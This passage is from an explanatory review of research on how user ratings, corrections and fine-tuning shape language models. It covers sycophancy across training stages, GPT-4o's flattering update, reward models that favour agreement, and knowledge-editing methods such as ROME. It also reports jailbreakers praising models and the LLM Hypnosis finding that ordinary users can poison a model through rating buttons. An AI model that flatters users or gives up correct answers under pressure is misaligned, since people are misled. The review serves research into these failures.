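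OLMo 3 was the only model in which preference training raised all three scores.

| Sycophancy of OLMo 3 7B, % | Pretrained | After example conversations | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

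The largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Training that doesn't use ratings can therefore also make a model more agreeable.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models for two kinds of sycophancy and found a more mixed result. When the question included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", even the pretrained models leaned towards it, and they leaned further if the suggestion came from a professor. But when the user merely objected after the model had answered, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave way more often than the pretrained model it came from.

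This last finding seems to conflict with OLMo 3's 78.4%, but the two teams applied different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues graded free-form answers and used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and an objection with no supporting argument. A model that changes its answer in response to an argument may be weighing evidence, however badly, but a bare objection gives it no evidence to weigh.

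The mixed results also fit the theory of amplification. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user was mistaken, and had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Feedback training can therefore increase sycophancy overall, reduce it, or barely change it, even if it makes some answers much worse.

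This evidence does not rule out the update as the cause of GPT-4o's sudden change. Each of OpenAI's updates involves new post-training, and going back to the previous version restored more balanced replies, so GPT-4o's original pretraining cannot explain the change. The open models also were not trained on users' ratings of their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that such ratings are worse than those of independent judges, because a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it.

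### Faults of ratings and faults in their use

Approval is still useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which feedback training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and Sharma and colleagues found that selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model made some forms of sycophancy less common. The drop in misconceptions is plausible, since many raters can recognise a well-known falsehood, although very few can tell when someone's birthday is wrong.

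User ratings are limited by what users know. Users who do not know that an answer is false cannot mark it down for being false, and collecting more ratings from such users only measures their approval more precisely. Even a justified thumbs-down does not show what the error is. Users would have to provide a correction to show that.

Other failures came from how OpenAI used the ratings. It chose how much weight to give them, had no release test for sycophancy, and gave favourable user reactions priority over its testers' doubts. Afterwards it promised to add such tests and to let problems of this kind block a release even when A/B results look good.

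Developers can also choose better raters. Hosking and colleagues suggest selecting a group of raters, training them and giving them an incentive to be accurate, or carefully combining the judgments of several raters. Raters with reliable sources and enough time could catch many errors that casual users miss, although the crowdworkers who overlooked assertive errors show that sources alone don't guarantee that they will.

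Shapira and colleagues propose instead subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the behaviour more common. For the birthday example, the same calculation gives a penalty of 0.43, the difference between the two approval rates. With that penalty, the model would invent the date as often after training as before. But to apply it, the developer would need a program that could tell when an answer was a guess.

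OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people may tire of, and with bad advice whose results they eventually see. It would help less with the scientist's birthday, because a user who never learns the real date has no reason to become dissatisfied.

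## Corrections typed by users and marks on faulty images: learning from being told what is wrong

Suppose a chatbot describes a scientist, making nine true claims and giving one false date of birth. If a user presses thumbs-down, the rating applies to the whole answer. Simple forms of feedback training then make the whole answer less likely, including the nine true claims. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which part of an output led to the rating.

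Ratings of whole answers are a weak signal of which claims are false, though a large number of them can help because true claims also turn up in answers that people like. Suppose every answer makes ten claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, and perfect raters press thumbs-down whenever an answer contains a falsehood. Every false claim would then be in a thumbs-down answer, but so would 61% of true claims (1 − 0.9⁹), because of errors elsewhere in the answer. If the raters judged each claim separately, no true claim would get a thumbs-down.

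Ratings of pictures have the same problem. A finger measuring 20 by 80 pixels fills about 0.15% of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel picture, and the rating also covers the face, the lighting and the background.

A correction removes much of this uncertainty because the user names the faulty claim or marks the faulty finger. The correction still has to be right, and the developer still has to find a way to use it.

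### Corrections in real conversations

Many people correct chatbots without being asked. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports 101 cases of feedback in 300 conversations, counting both remarks such as "that's wrong" and rephrased requests. The researchers automatically extracted more than 170,000 examples from a million conversations and used them to train a model that matched human preferences better.

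Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the same five types of feedback:

- praise, such as "Great job!"
- rephrasing the request
- saying that the answer is wrong, without a correction
- saying that it is wrong and how to fix it
- asking for information that the answer left out

The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. The collections were LMSYS, from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. The table shows how many of these messages contained feedback.

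| Collection | Second message | Third | Fourth | Fifth and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 43 of 74 | 26 of 32 | 13 of 17 | 24 of 25 |
| WildChat | 30 of 34 | 24 of 30 | 26 of 29 | 85 of 86 |

Most of the later feedback was negative. These shares are higher than they would be for chatbot use in general, because the LMSYS sample included only conversations in which the 2024 study had already found feedback, and the WildChat sample included only those with at least two user messages. People who got a good first answer may have left without sending a second message, so their conversations would not be counted.

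Praise was a poor guide to good answers. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. They were the best written requests in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS. Many of those in LMSYS were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. A developer who trained a model towards praised answers would therefore reward some answers to jailbreaks.

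These comparisons rely on a language model to find the feedback. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### Training on what users typed

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a complaint's content is useful for training, beyond the fact that someone complained. They took conversations containing a complaint and used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers to the original requests. For one version they gave it only the request, and for the other they added the first answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

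They measured the results on MTBench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and harder and come from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table gives the scores when the training data came from WildChat.

| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
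| Original answers, sorted by praise or complaint | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Models trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the user's complaint scored best on MTBench but much worse on WildBench. With LMSYS data, WildBench scores also fell, and only Vicuna improved on MTBench. Much of the gain over the untrained models came from GPT-4o-mini's better writing, since training on its new answers to random requests helped even without feedback.

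Liu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and later add that it should be vegan. Training on the revised answer teaches the model to give a vegan recipe to a person who asked only for pasta. Guessing at unstated wishes may help when a request is vague, but when it is precise, guessing can make the model follow the instructions less closely.

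Both benchmarks grade the overall quality of answers, so the experiment does not show whether corrections reduce invented facts.

### Whether the graders miss the improvement

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who also conducted the 2024 study, blame the graders for part of this disappointing record. They started with 500 difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and good answers from OpenAI's o3. They had another model write four faulty versions of each answer, each with one error inserted in a different way, for a total of 2,000. One faulty answer told the user to delete every account in a database instead of only the inactive ones.

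This is close to the case of nine true claims and one false one, except that the researchers know where the error is. They asked two models to improve the answers, with different amounts of help.

| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash, % fixed | Qwen3-8B, % fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an error | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| That there was an error | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the error was | 92.8 | 65.9 |
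| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. The smaller model gained far more from being told how to fix the error, probably because it was less often able to find the error itself.

The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89% when it was given the complaint, and Qwen's rose from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable than those for the inserted errors. An automatic judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with a human checker was only 0.24 for the real complaints, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge also counted a revision as successful if it did what the user asked, even if the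 user was mistaken.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge both revisions without telling it about the feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the fixed answer in 55% of the cases with inserted errors and 34% of the real cases. The revisions made without feedback had more style changes, which the judge seems to have favoured.

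This weakens Liu and colleagues' finding that an automatic judge, comparing two versions of each GPT-4o-mini answer, did not prefer the one that used the user's complaint. It does less to explain the drop in WildBench scores, where GPT-4 graded answers to new questions that had no complaints attached. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to hold for training, but they trained no models.

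### Corrections that end with the conversation

The revisions in that experiment did not change the models. When a user types "he was born in the autumn", the correction becomes part of the text that the model reads before it writes its next reply. It can influence every later reply in that conversation, but the model's weights stay the same. Another person who asks for the birthday, or the same user in a new conversation, gets an answer from the same model as before.

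Some chatbots can save a correction as memory, a note that the program adds to the same user's later conversations. The note helps only that user, and only when the program retrieves it.

Even within a conversation, a model may not fully use a correction. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents this resistance and rules out several likely causes, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data, but does not explain it. Changing how the answers were sampled helped only modestly. Models can also give in too easily, as GPT-4 did when it changed a correct answer about rice production because the user doubted it. A model should accept a correction only if the correction is true, but it often cannot tell.

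To change the answer for everyone, a developer has to retrain the model or give it a source to consult. Retraining on users' reactions is also difficult because each round of training affects the answers that users react to in the next.

### A model retrained every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this process over periods of up to a year. A small language model did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Most of the experiments used WebShop, a simulated shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. If the judge rejected an attempt, the model could try again with the user's comment as a hint, and it also trained on successful second attempts. Kongsilp ran 127 of these trials with different judges, all with simulated users.

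When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's average score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved almost as quickly and then declined. In the year-long version, where it also read users' comments, the average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

Kongsilp also tried a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. The second version of this reader scored politeness as approval. When the model bought nothing for one simulated shopper, the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the reader gave the attempt the top score. Three of the five models trained with this reader fell to scores between 0 and 3 after a single night in which each learned from between one and three such failures. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

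A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of models trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. This version accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that knew the outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few examples caused the decline.

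In another test the model worked in customer service, where customers could not see whether it had changed their booking or order correctly. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. Although the reader interpreted their replies correctly, 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The share of exam tasks completed by the larger of the two models tested fell from 23% to 4% after 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the misleading thanks account for only part of the fall.

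The models in these trials were tiny, and most conditions had only three to five runs. On WebShop, nearly all of the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase instead of running out of steps. The customer-service result is still relevant to invented facts, because a user who thanks a chatbot for giving a false birthday is in the same position as those customers.

### Marks on faulty pictures

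People can usually see the sixth finger in a generated picture, so feedback on images avoids part of this problem. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked people to click on the faulty places in 18,000 generated pictures, with each click marking a small disc. The annotators also marked words in the request that the picture had ignored, and scored each picture from 1 to 5 on plausibility and other qualities. Three people judged each picture, and the researchers trained a model to predict the marks and scores.

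Liang and colleagues used predicted plausibility scores to improve a generator called Muse, and predicted marks to repair finished pictures. To improve Muse, they had it make eight pictures for each of about 12,600 requests, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring picture for each request if the score was high enough. In a comparison on 100 new requests, people found the fine-tuned model's picture more plausible than the original model's 52% of the time and less plausible 17% of the time. For repairs, Muse repainted the marked areas. The researchers left training the generator directly on the marks to later work.

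In *DiffDoctor*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used marks on faulty images to train an image generator. They built a detector that gives every pixel a probability of being part of a fault, then adjusted the generator to lower those probabilities. Their first detector, trained on Liang and colleagues' marks, flagged almost every face and limb. Hands in the marked pictures were usually wrong, so the detector had learned to treat all hands as faults. A generator trained against it soon produced only blur, which contains no hands to flag. The researchers fixed this by adding real photographs to the detector's training data, along with about 2,000 difficult pictures that they marked by hand and many more that the detector labelled itself.

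Training with the better detector cut the share of faulty pictures from FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast open generator, from 83% to 22%. Training it to raise a single score for the whole picture left the share at 81%. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because Wang and colleagues measured faults with the same kind of detector that the generator was trained to satisfy. When 24 people compared pictures from before and after the training, they judged the later one to have fewer faults 64% of the time.

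Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They reduced anatomical errors by training on pairs of correct and deliberately damaged pictures. They compared this with training on pairs of separately generated pictures, keeping the requests, the number of pairs and the training method the same. An automatic judge that agreed with people in 82% of cases counted the pictures with anatomical errors.

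| Training pairs | FLUX.1-dev, % with errors | SDXL, % with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 87.3 |
| Two separately generated pictures | 41.5 | 82.3 |
| A good picture and a copy with one damaged area | 29.3 | 77.5 |

The advantage of the damaged copies follows from what this kind of training measures. Roughly,

preference gap = improvement in fit to the good picture − improvement in fit to the bad picture

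and training increases the gap. Where the two pictures are identical, the two terms largely cancel. In a pair that differs only in one hand, nearly all of the remaining difference comes from the hand. Two separately generated pictures also differ in pose, clothing and background, and any of these could explain why one is better.

Giving the damaged area extra weight in training lowered FLUX.1-dev's error rate only a little further, from 29.3% to 28.3%, so most of the benefit came from the close match between the pictures. These results cover faces, hands and whole bodies together, and there is no separate figure for wrong numbers of fingers. A typed correction could supply similar pairs for text, with two answers that are identical except for the date of birth.

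Local feedback can also protect the parts of a picture that were already good. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, show that training on a whole-picture score can make a generator answer the same request with an entirely different picture. Their method instead maximises

reward − β × (change outside the marked area)

where β sets how strongly the training penalises changes elsewhere. The faulty area can then improve while the rest of the picture stays nearly the same.

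More detailed feedback is not always better. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, trained some reward models on people's overall scores for about 5,000 pictures. Other models first predicted detailed qualities, such as whether a picture was distorted, bright or funny, and then combined them into an overall score. The simpler models predicted people's preferences better and would also have needed fewer labels. A language model had supplied the detailed labels, which may have made them less accurate. Detailed feedback did help in a second, artificial test, where the researchers knew which qualities determined the preference. A mark on a malformed hand identifies the fault much more directly than a label such as "bright" or "funny".

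### Mistaken and malicious corrections

Many corrections are unsuitable for training even when the user means well. A request for vegan pasta, for example, should be remembered only for the user who made it, if at all. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which real complaints should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It accepted only 48% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions.

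This filter separates personal wishes from general faults, but it does not show whether a correction is true. A user may confidently replace a scientist's real birthday with a wrong one, and the message will look like a genuine correction. Agreement among users would help with random slips but not with popular misconceptions. The developer can at least see from a typed correction which claim to check against an outside source, which takes one search instead of ten.

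Some users will also give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that people with only ordinary access to a chatbot and its rating buttons could change the model's behaviour for all its users, and that hundreds of examples were enough to produce measurable effects.

How much harm a correction can do depends on how it is used. If a user types in a false birthday and it stays in that conversation or in that user's saved memory, it misleads mainly that user. Once a developer trains the model on it, everyone who asks may get the false date. Developers therefore have reason to check a correction more strictly before training on it than before storing it as a note. Training on even a true correction may also change the model's other answers.

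## Moving France's capital to Lyon: what changing one fact does to others

A developer may know which answer is wrong, perhaps from a user's correction, and what the right answer is. Training the model on the right answer can still damage other answers, because many facts share the same weights. This unintended change in other answers is called collateral change.

### Why a change to one fact spreads

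Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain the spread by treating the model as a simple memory. When the model reads about a subject, such as France, it computes a list of numbers that acts as the subject's key. Each possible answer also has a list of numbers. A table of weights, W, connects the two:

score of an answer = answer's numbers × W × subject's key

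The model gives the answer with the highest score. Because all subjects share W, a training step on one of them affects the others:

change in an answer's score for another subject = change in its score for the trained subject × overlap of the two keys

The overlap is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys with nothing in common.

Suppose training raises the score of "Lyon" by 8 as the capital of France, and the keys for France and Belgium have an overlap of 0.5. The score of "Lyon" as the capital of Belgium then rises by 4. If "Brussels" was ahead of "Lyon" by only 3, the model will now name Lyon as Belgium's capital. If it was ahead by 6, the answer stays the same, but the lead has shrunk to 2 and a later update could reverse it. (These numbers are invented.)

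Kaplan and colleagues tested the idea by teaching a model which countries various made-up places were in. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After training on a million facts with realistic names, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew had fallen 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell more than 4 points.

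The researchers also tried names in between, with 10,000 facts of each kind. The table compares the damage with how similar the model's internal representations of the names were, before training, to those of real cities.

| Made-up names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| The same, with one part made random | 0.64 | 7.2 |
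| The same, with two parts made random | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |

The damage rose with the similarity, as the theory predicts. The theory predicts only this order, though, and not the size of each fall.

### One false fact at a time

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, replaced single facts with plausible false ones and checked how this affected related facts. One example changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon.

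They first built FactProp, a network of 432,562 facts that connect 100,015 entities, such as people, places and companies. A language model proposed the facts, and the researchers kept those they could confirm in Wikidata, a public database. They left out relations with several right answers, such as a person's children, because a changed answer might still be correct. Two facts are one step apart if they share an entity, so a fact about France's currency would be one step from the fact about its capital.

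The researchers tested four open models, three from the Qwen family and Gemma 4, with between 2 billion and 31 billion parameters. For each false fact, they fine-tuned a model on 650 questions with answers: 150 taught the false fact in different wordings, 400 covered distant parts of the network and 100 came from other subjects. The last two groups were meant to protect the model's other knowledge.

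Before training, the researchers picked up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five steps and kept those the model answered correctly. After training, they asked the same questions in the same words and calculated

flip rate = answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were right before

The average was 36% over about 139,000 comparisons. One possible cause is confusion between similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, so the researchers grouped the results by how similarly the two entities' names were spelled.

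| Similarity of names (0 to 1) | Share of comparisons, % | Flip rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5 | 35.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.8 and above | 0.8 | 63.5 |

Very similar names raised the risk, but they were too rare to explain most of the flips. This is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' results, which concern similarity inside the network. "Bergadena" and "Milan" share few letters, but the model may represent both as cities.

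### Well-connected facts

Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts in the network have the same answer. By this measure, facts whose answer is "United States" are among the most popular. In all four models, correct answers to popular facts flipped more often than correct answers to rare ones.

This does not necessarily contradict earlier research, which found that models have more trouble with rare facts. The earlier studies measured how well models learn rare facts and retain newly learned ones, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at facts the models already had right. The apparent effect of popularity may also be due to something else, such as the type of question, since a question about a city's country is more likely to have a popular answer than one about a game's developer. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated the two.

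The paper's other main claim, that changing a popular fact spreads more errors than changing a rare one, has weaker support. The pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. In a later experiment on that model, with ten updates of each kind, changing rare facts flipped more answers (85.1%) than changing popular ones (80.5%).

The researchers used their finding about fragile facts to design a remedy, PopAnchor. During training it adds a penalty whenever the model's answers to a small set of popular questions start to change:

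training loss = loss on the new material + 0.1 × change in the popular answers

Popular questions worked best, but 100 of them only reduced Qwen3.5-9B's average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%. Rare questions reduced it to 71.6% and random ones to 74.7%.

PopAnchor did better on a batch of 100 false facts from MQuAKE-CF, a public test, cutting Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate from 89.7% to 41.4%. It cut Gemma 4's rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, but protecting random questions raised that rate to 35.1%. It is hard to see why protecting some answers would do so much harm, and the results may vary a lot between runs.

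### How many answers would have flipped anyway

Any fine-tuning can change some answers, so the flip rates need a baseline. The obvious baseline is a model trained on the 500 other questions without the false fact. Zhang and colleagues report no such run. They asked each model 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage but give no scores.

The rates at different distances suggest the baseline could be high. In the PopAnchor experiment, without the remedy, Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate was 93.9% one step from the false fact and still 74.6% five steps away. If most of the damage had spread along the links between facts, the rate would probably have fallen more steeply. The difference of about 19 points may better indicate the effect of being close to the false fact, although the questions differed at each distance.

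The same model's average flip rate was 52% in the comparison of names, well below the 80% in the PopAnchor experiment. The researchers do not explain the gap. The finding about popular answers also needs a baseline, because those answers might flip more often even after harmless training.

Some flips may not be errors, because the researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected name or a known alias. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of a synonym or a difference in format.

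The experiment also differs from a real correction because it teaches falsehoods. A model has learned many things about France that conflict with Lyon being the capital, but very little that conflicts with a stranger's true birthday. Real corrections might therefore do less damage, but Zhang and colleagues did not test any. They also used only one training method, which adds a small set of trainable weights and freezes the original ones.

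### Vermilion sand

Training a model on a new fact can change its answers to unrelated questions, even when the fact doesn't contradict those answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on a passage that named vermilion as the colour most often associated with joy. The models then became more likely to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. The researchers call this priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences the response to the next.

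The passage is one of 1,320 in their Outlandish dataset, which ranges from true statements to scrambled words. Each passage contains one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The researchers trained a model on one passage at a time, mixed in with ordinary training data, and then gave it unrelated sentences to complete on the same theme. They calculated

priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

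A high score does not always mean many errors. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but the model will still output another word 999 times in 1,000.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was. A keyword usually spread to other sentences if, before training, the model had given it a probability of less than about one in 1,000 in the passage, and spread very little if the probability was higher. The pattern appeared in three families of models, and training on a passage three times was enough to produce it. When the researchers put the passages in the prompt instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

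By this measure, "Lyon" as the capital of France should spread easily. A true correction could also spread easily, because a model confident in a wrong answer gives the right one a low probability.

The effects of surprising text can also last. An earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), found that models still retained passages contradicting common knowledge after 10,000 further training steps, but lost ordinary and scrambled versions sooner. After training on a passage that dated the arrival of mammals to 79 million years ago, the model used "79" for how fast mammals run.

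The 2025 study tested two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the passage so that other words lead up to the surprising one, for example by describing a bright orange-red before naming it as vermilion. On the 48 passages that had caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models.

The other method discards the largest 8% of the changes that training makes to the weights. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, while the model still retained the passage and predicted ordinary text as well as before. Developers who discard changes usually keep the largest ones, so the researchers found this method by accident. They do not know why it works or what causes priming.

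### Learning thousands of new facts

Developers usually add many facts at once. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used real facts, partly because they were concerned that false ones might behave differently. They asked a version of PaLM 2 about each fact many times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

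The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more errors on facts it had known. The largest effect came from training on unknown facts alone. When the researchers stopped this training early, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had most consistently got right before. After 50 passes through the data, it correctly answered 55.8%. A model trained for as long on well-known facts scored 98.4%.

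Stopping training early prevents most of the damage, mainly because the model has not yet learned most of the new facts, so it does not help a developer who needs the model to learn a particular correction. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". With this change, accuracy on the questions the model answered did not fall with longer training, but the method teaches the model to abstain and does not supply the missing facts.

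Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, but others have since found the same effect elsewhere. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found it in longer texts and in general instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer Qwen and Llama models. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested the model on other facts it had known well. Accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. They also ran the kind of control that FactProp lacks, leaving out the unknown facts, and accuracy ended at 96%.

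Learning 8,000 new facts therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points, less than half the 36% average flip rate that Zhang and colleagues found after teaching one false fact. Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model answered correctly every time, while Zhang and colleagues kept any fact it got right once, including some it may barely have known.

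The two teams that studied new facts explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. In support, they found that training on unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, also increased errors on other kinds, such as who founded something. Kaplan and colleagues think the main cause is interference between similar keys, because a habit of guessing should spread just as easily from random identifiers. That argument is not conclusive, since identifiers look so unlike real names that a model might learn to guess only about them.

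Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation, which penalises the model for giving different probabilities from a frozen copy of itself saved early in training. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, which is to add a small number of known facts near the end of training.

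In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Zhang and colleagues also changed only attention layers, yet many answers flipped. They trained much harder on a single fact, so limiting which layers can change may not be enough to protect old facts.

### Editing the weights directly

Knowledge editing tries to avoid these side effects by calculating a small change to the weights for one fact. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. To move France's capital to Lyon, it works roughly as follows:

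1. Find where the model looks up the fact. The researchers disrupted the model's reading of a subject's name, then restored its internal activations one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the network.
2. Record the key that the chosen layer receives when the model reads "France".
3. Search for an output from that layer, called a value, that would make the model answer "Lyon".
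4. Change the layer's weights just enough for the key to produce the new value.

In its simplest form, the last step is

new weights = old weights + (new value − old value) × key ÷ (key's length)²

where multiplying the value by the key gives a table the same size as the weights. Keys that overlap with France's are still affected, so ROME adjusts the formula to protect the keys that the layer sees most often. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers.

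Published tests of such methods reported success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested them by supplying correct answers to questions that models had actually answered wrongly. Each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model. On Llama 2, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time, MEMIT 55.2%, and the worst method 1.2%.

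Most of the gap came from how earlier studies scored answers. Suppose a model is asked whom Grete Stern married, and the right answer is "Horacio Coppola". The usual test supplies each correct word before checking the next, so a model that would have started with the wrong first name can still get credit for "Coppola". The test also cuts off the answer at the correct length. One edited model was supposed to answer "April 1st" but wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the test would ignore everything after "April 1st".

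Yang and colleagues made the test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 edits to Llama 3. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME, % correct | MEMIT, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
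| Answer not cut to the correct length | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Repeated edits did far more damage. When the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another to the same model, average success fell to about 10%. ROME and MEMIT were close to zero, partly because each new edit disrupted earlier ones. Most methods also ruined the model's answers to unrelated questions. The exception, which stores new facts outside the original weights, preserved unrelated answers perfectly but almost never produced the new facts.

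### Half a million edits

Newer methods hold up through many more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one called StableEdit on up to 20,000 edits from each of four collections. Llama 3 gave the new answers 81% to 98% of the time when edited with StableEdit, but less than 1% of the time on all four collections when edited with MEMIT. After 500,000 StableEdit edits from one collection, the model still gave the new answers 72% of the time, compared with 25% before editing. Its accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 54%. In a separate test, the model's general language skills stayed close to their original level through 30,000 edits.

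StableEdit keeps a running record of what the calculated changes have in common and removes that shared part from each new edit. Successive edits then interfere less with one another because they affect the weights in nearly independent ways. The record becomes more accurate as edits accumulate, so early edits help later ones succeed. When the shared part was not removed, the edits had almost no effect.

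These scores are not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' because the tests and questions differ. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that existing methods often do well when the test supplies the correct words but much worse when the model must continue from its own. Other new methods have improved on earlier ones. The method in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) preserved general abilities better over 10,000 edits than AlphaEdit, a widely used successor to MEMIT.

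### Consequences that do not follow

Correcting one fact should also change some of a model's other answers. If France moved its capital to Lyon, the river through the capital would no longer be the Seine. An edit can therefore fail by changing too few answers as well as too many.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. For example, after an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model's answers should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The main editing methods did not make these changes consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them.

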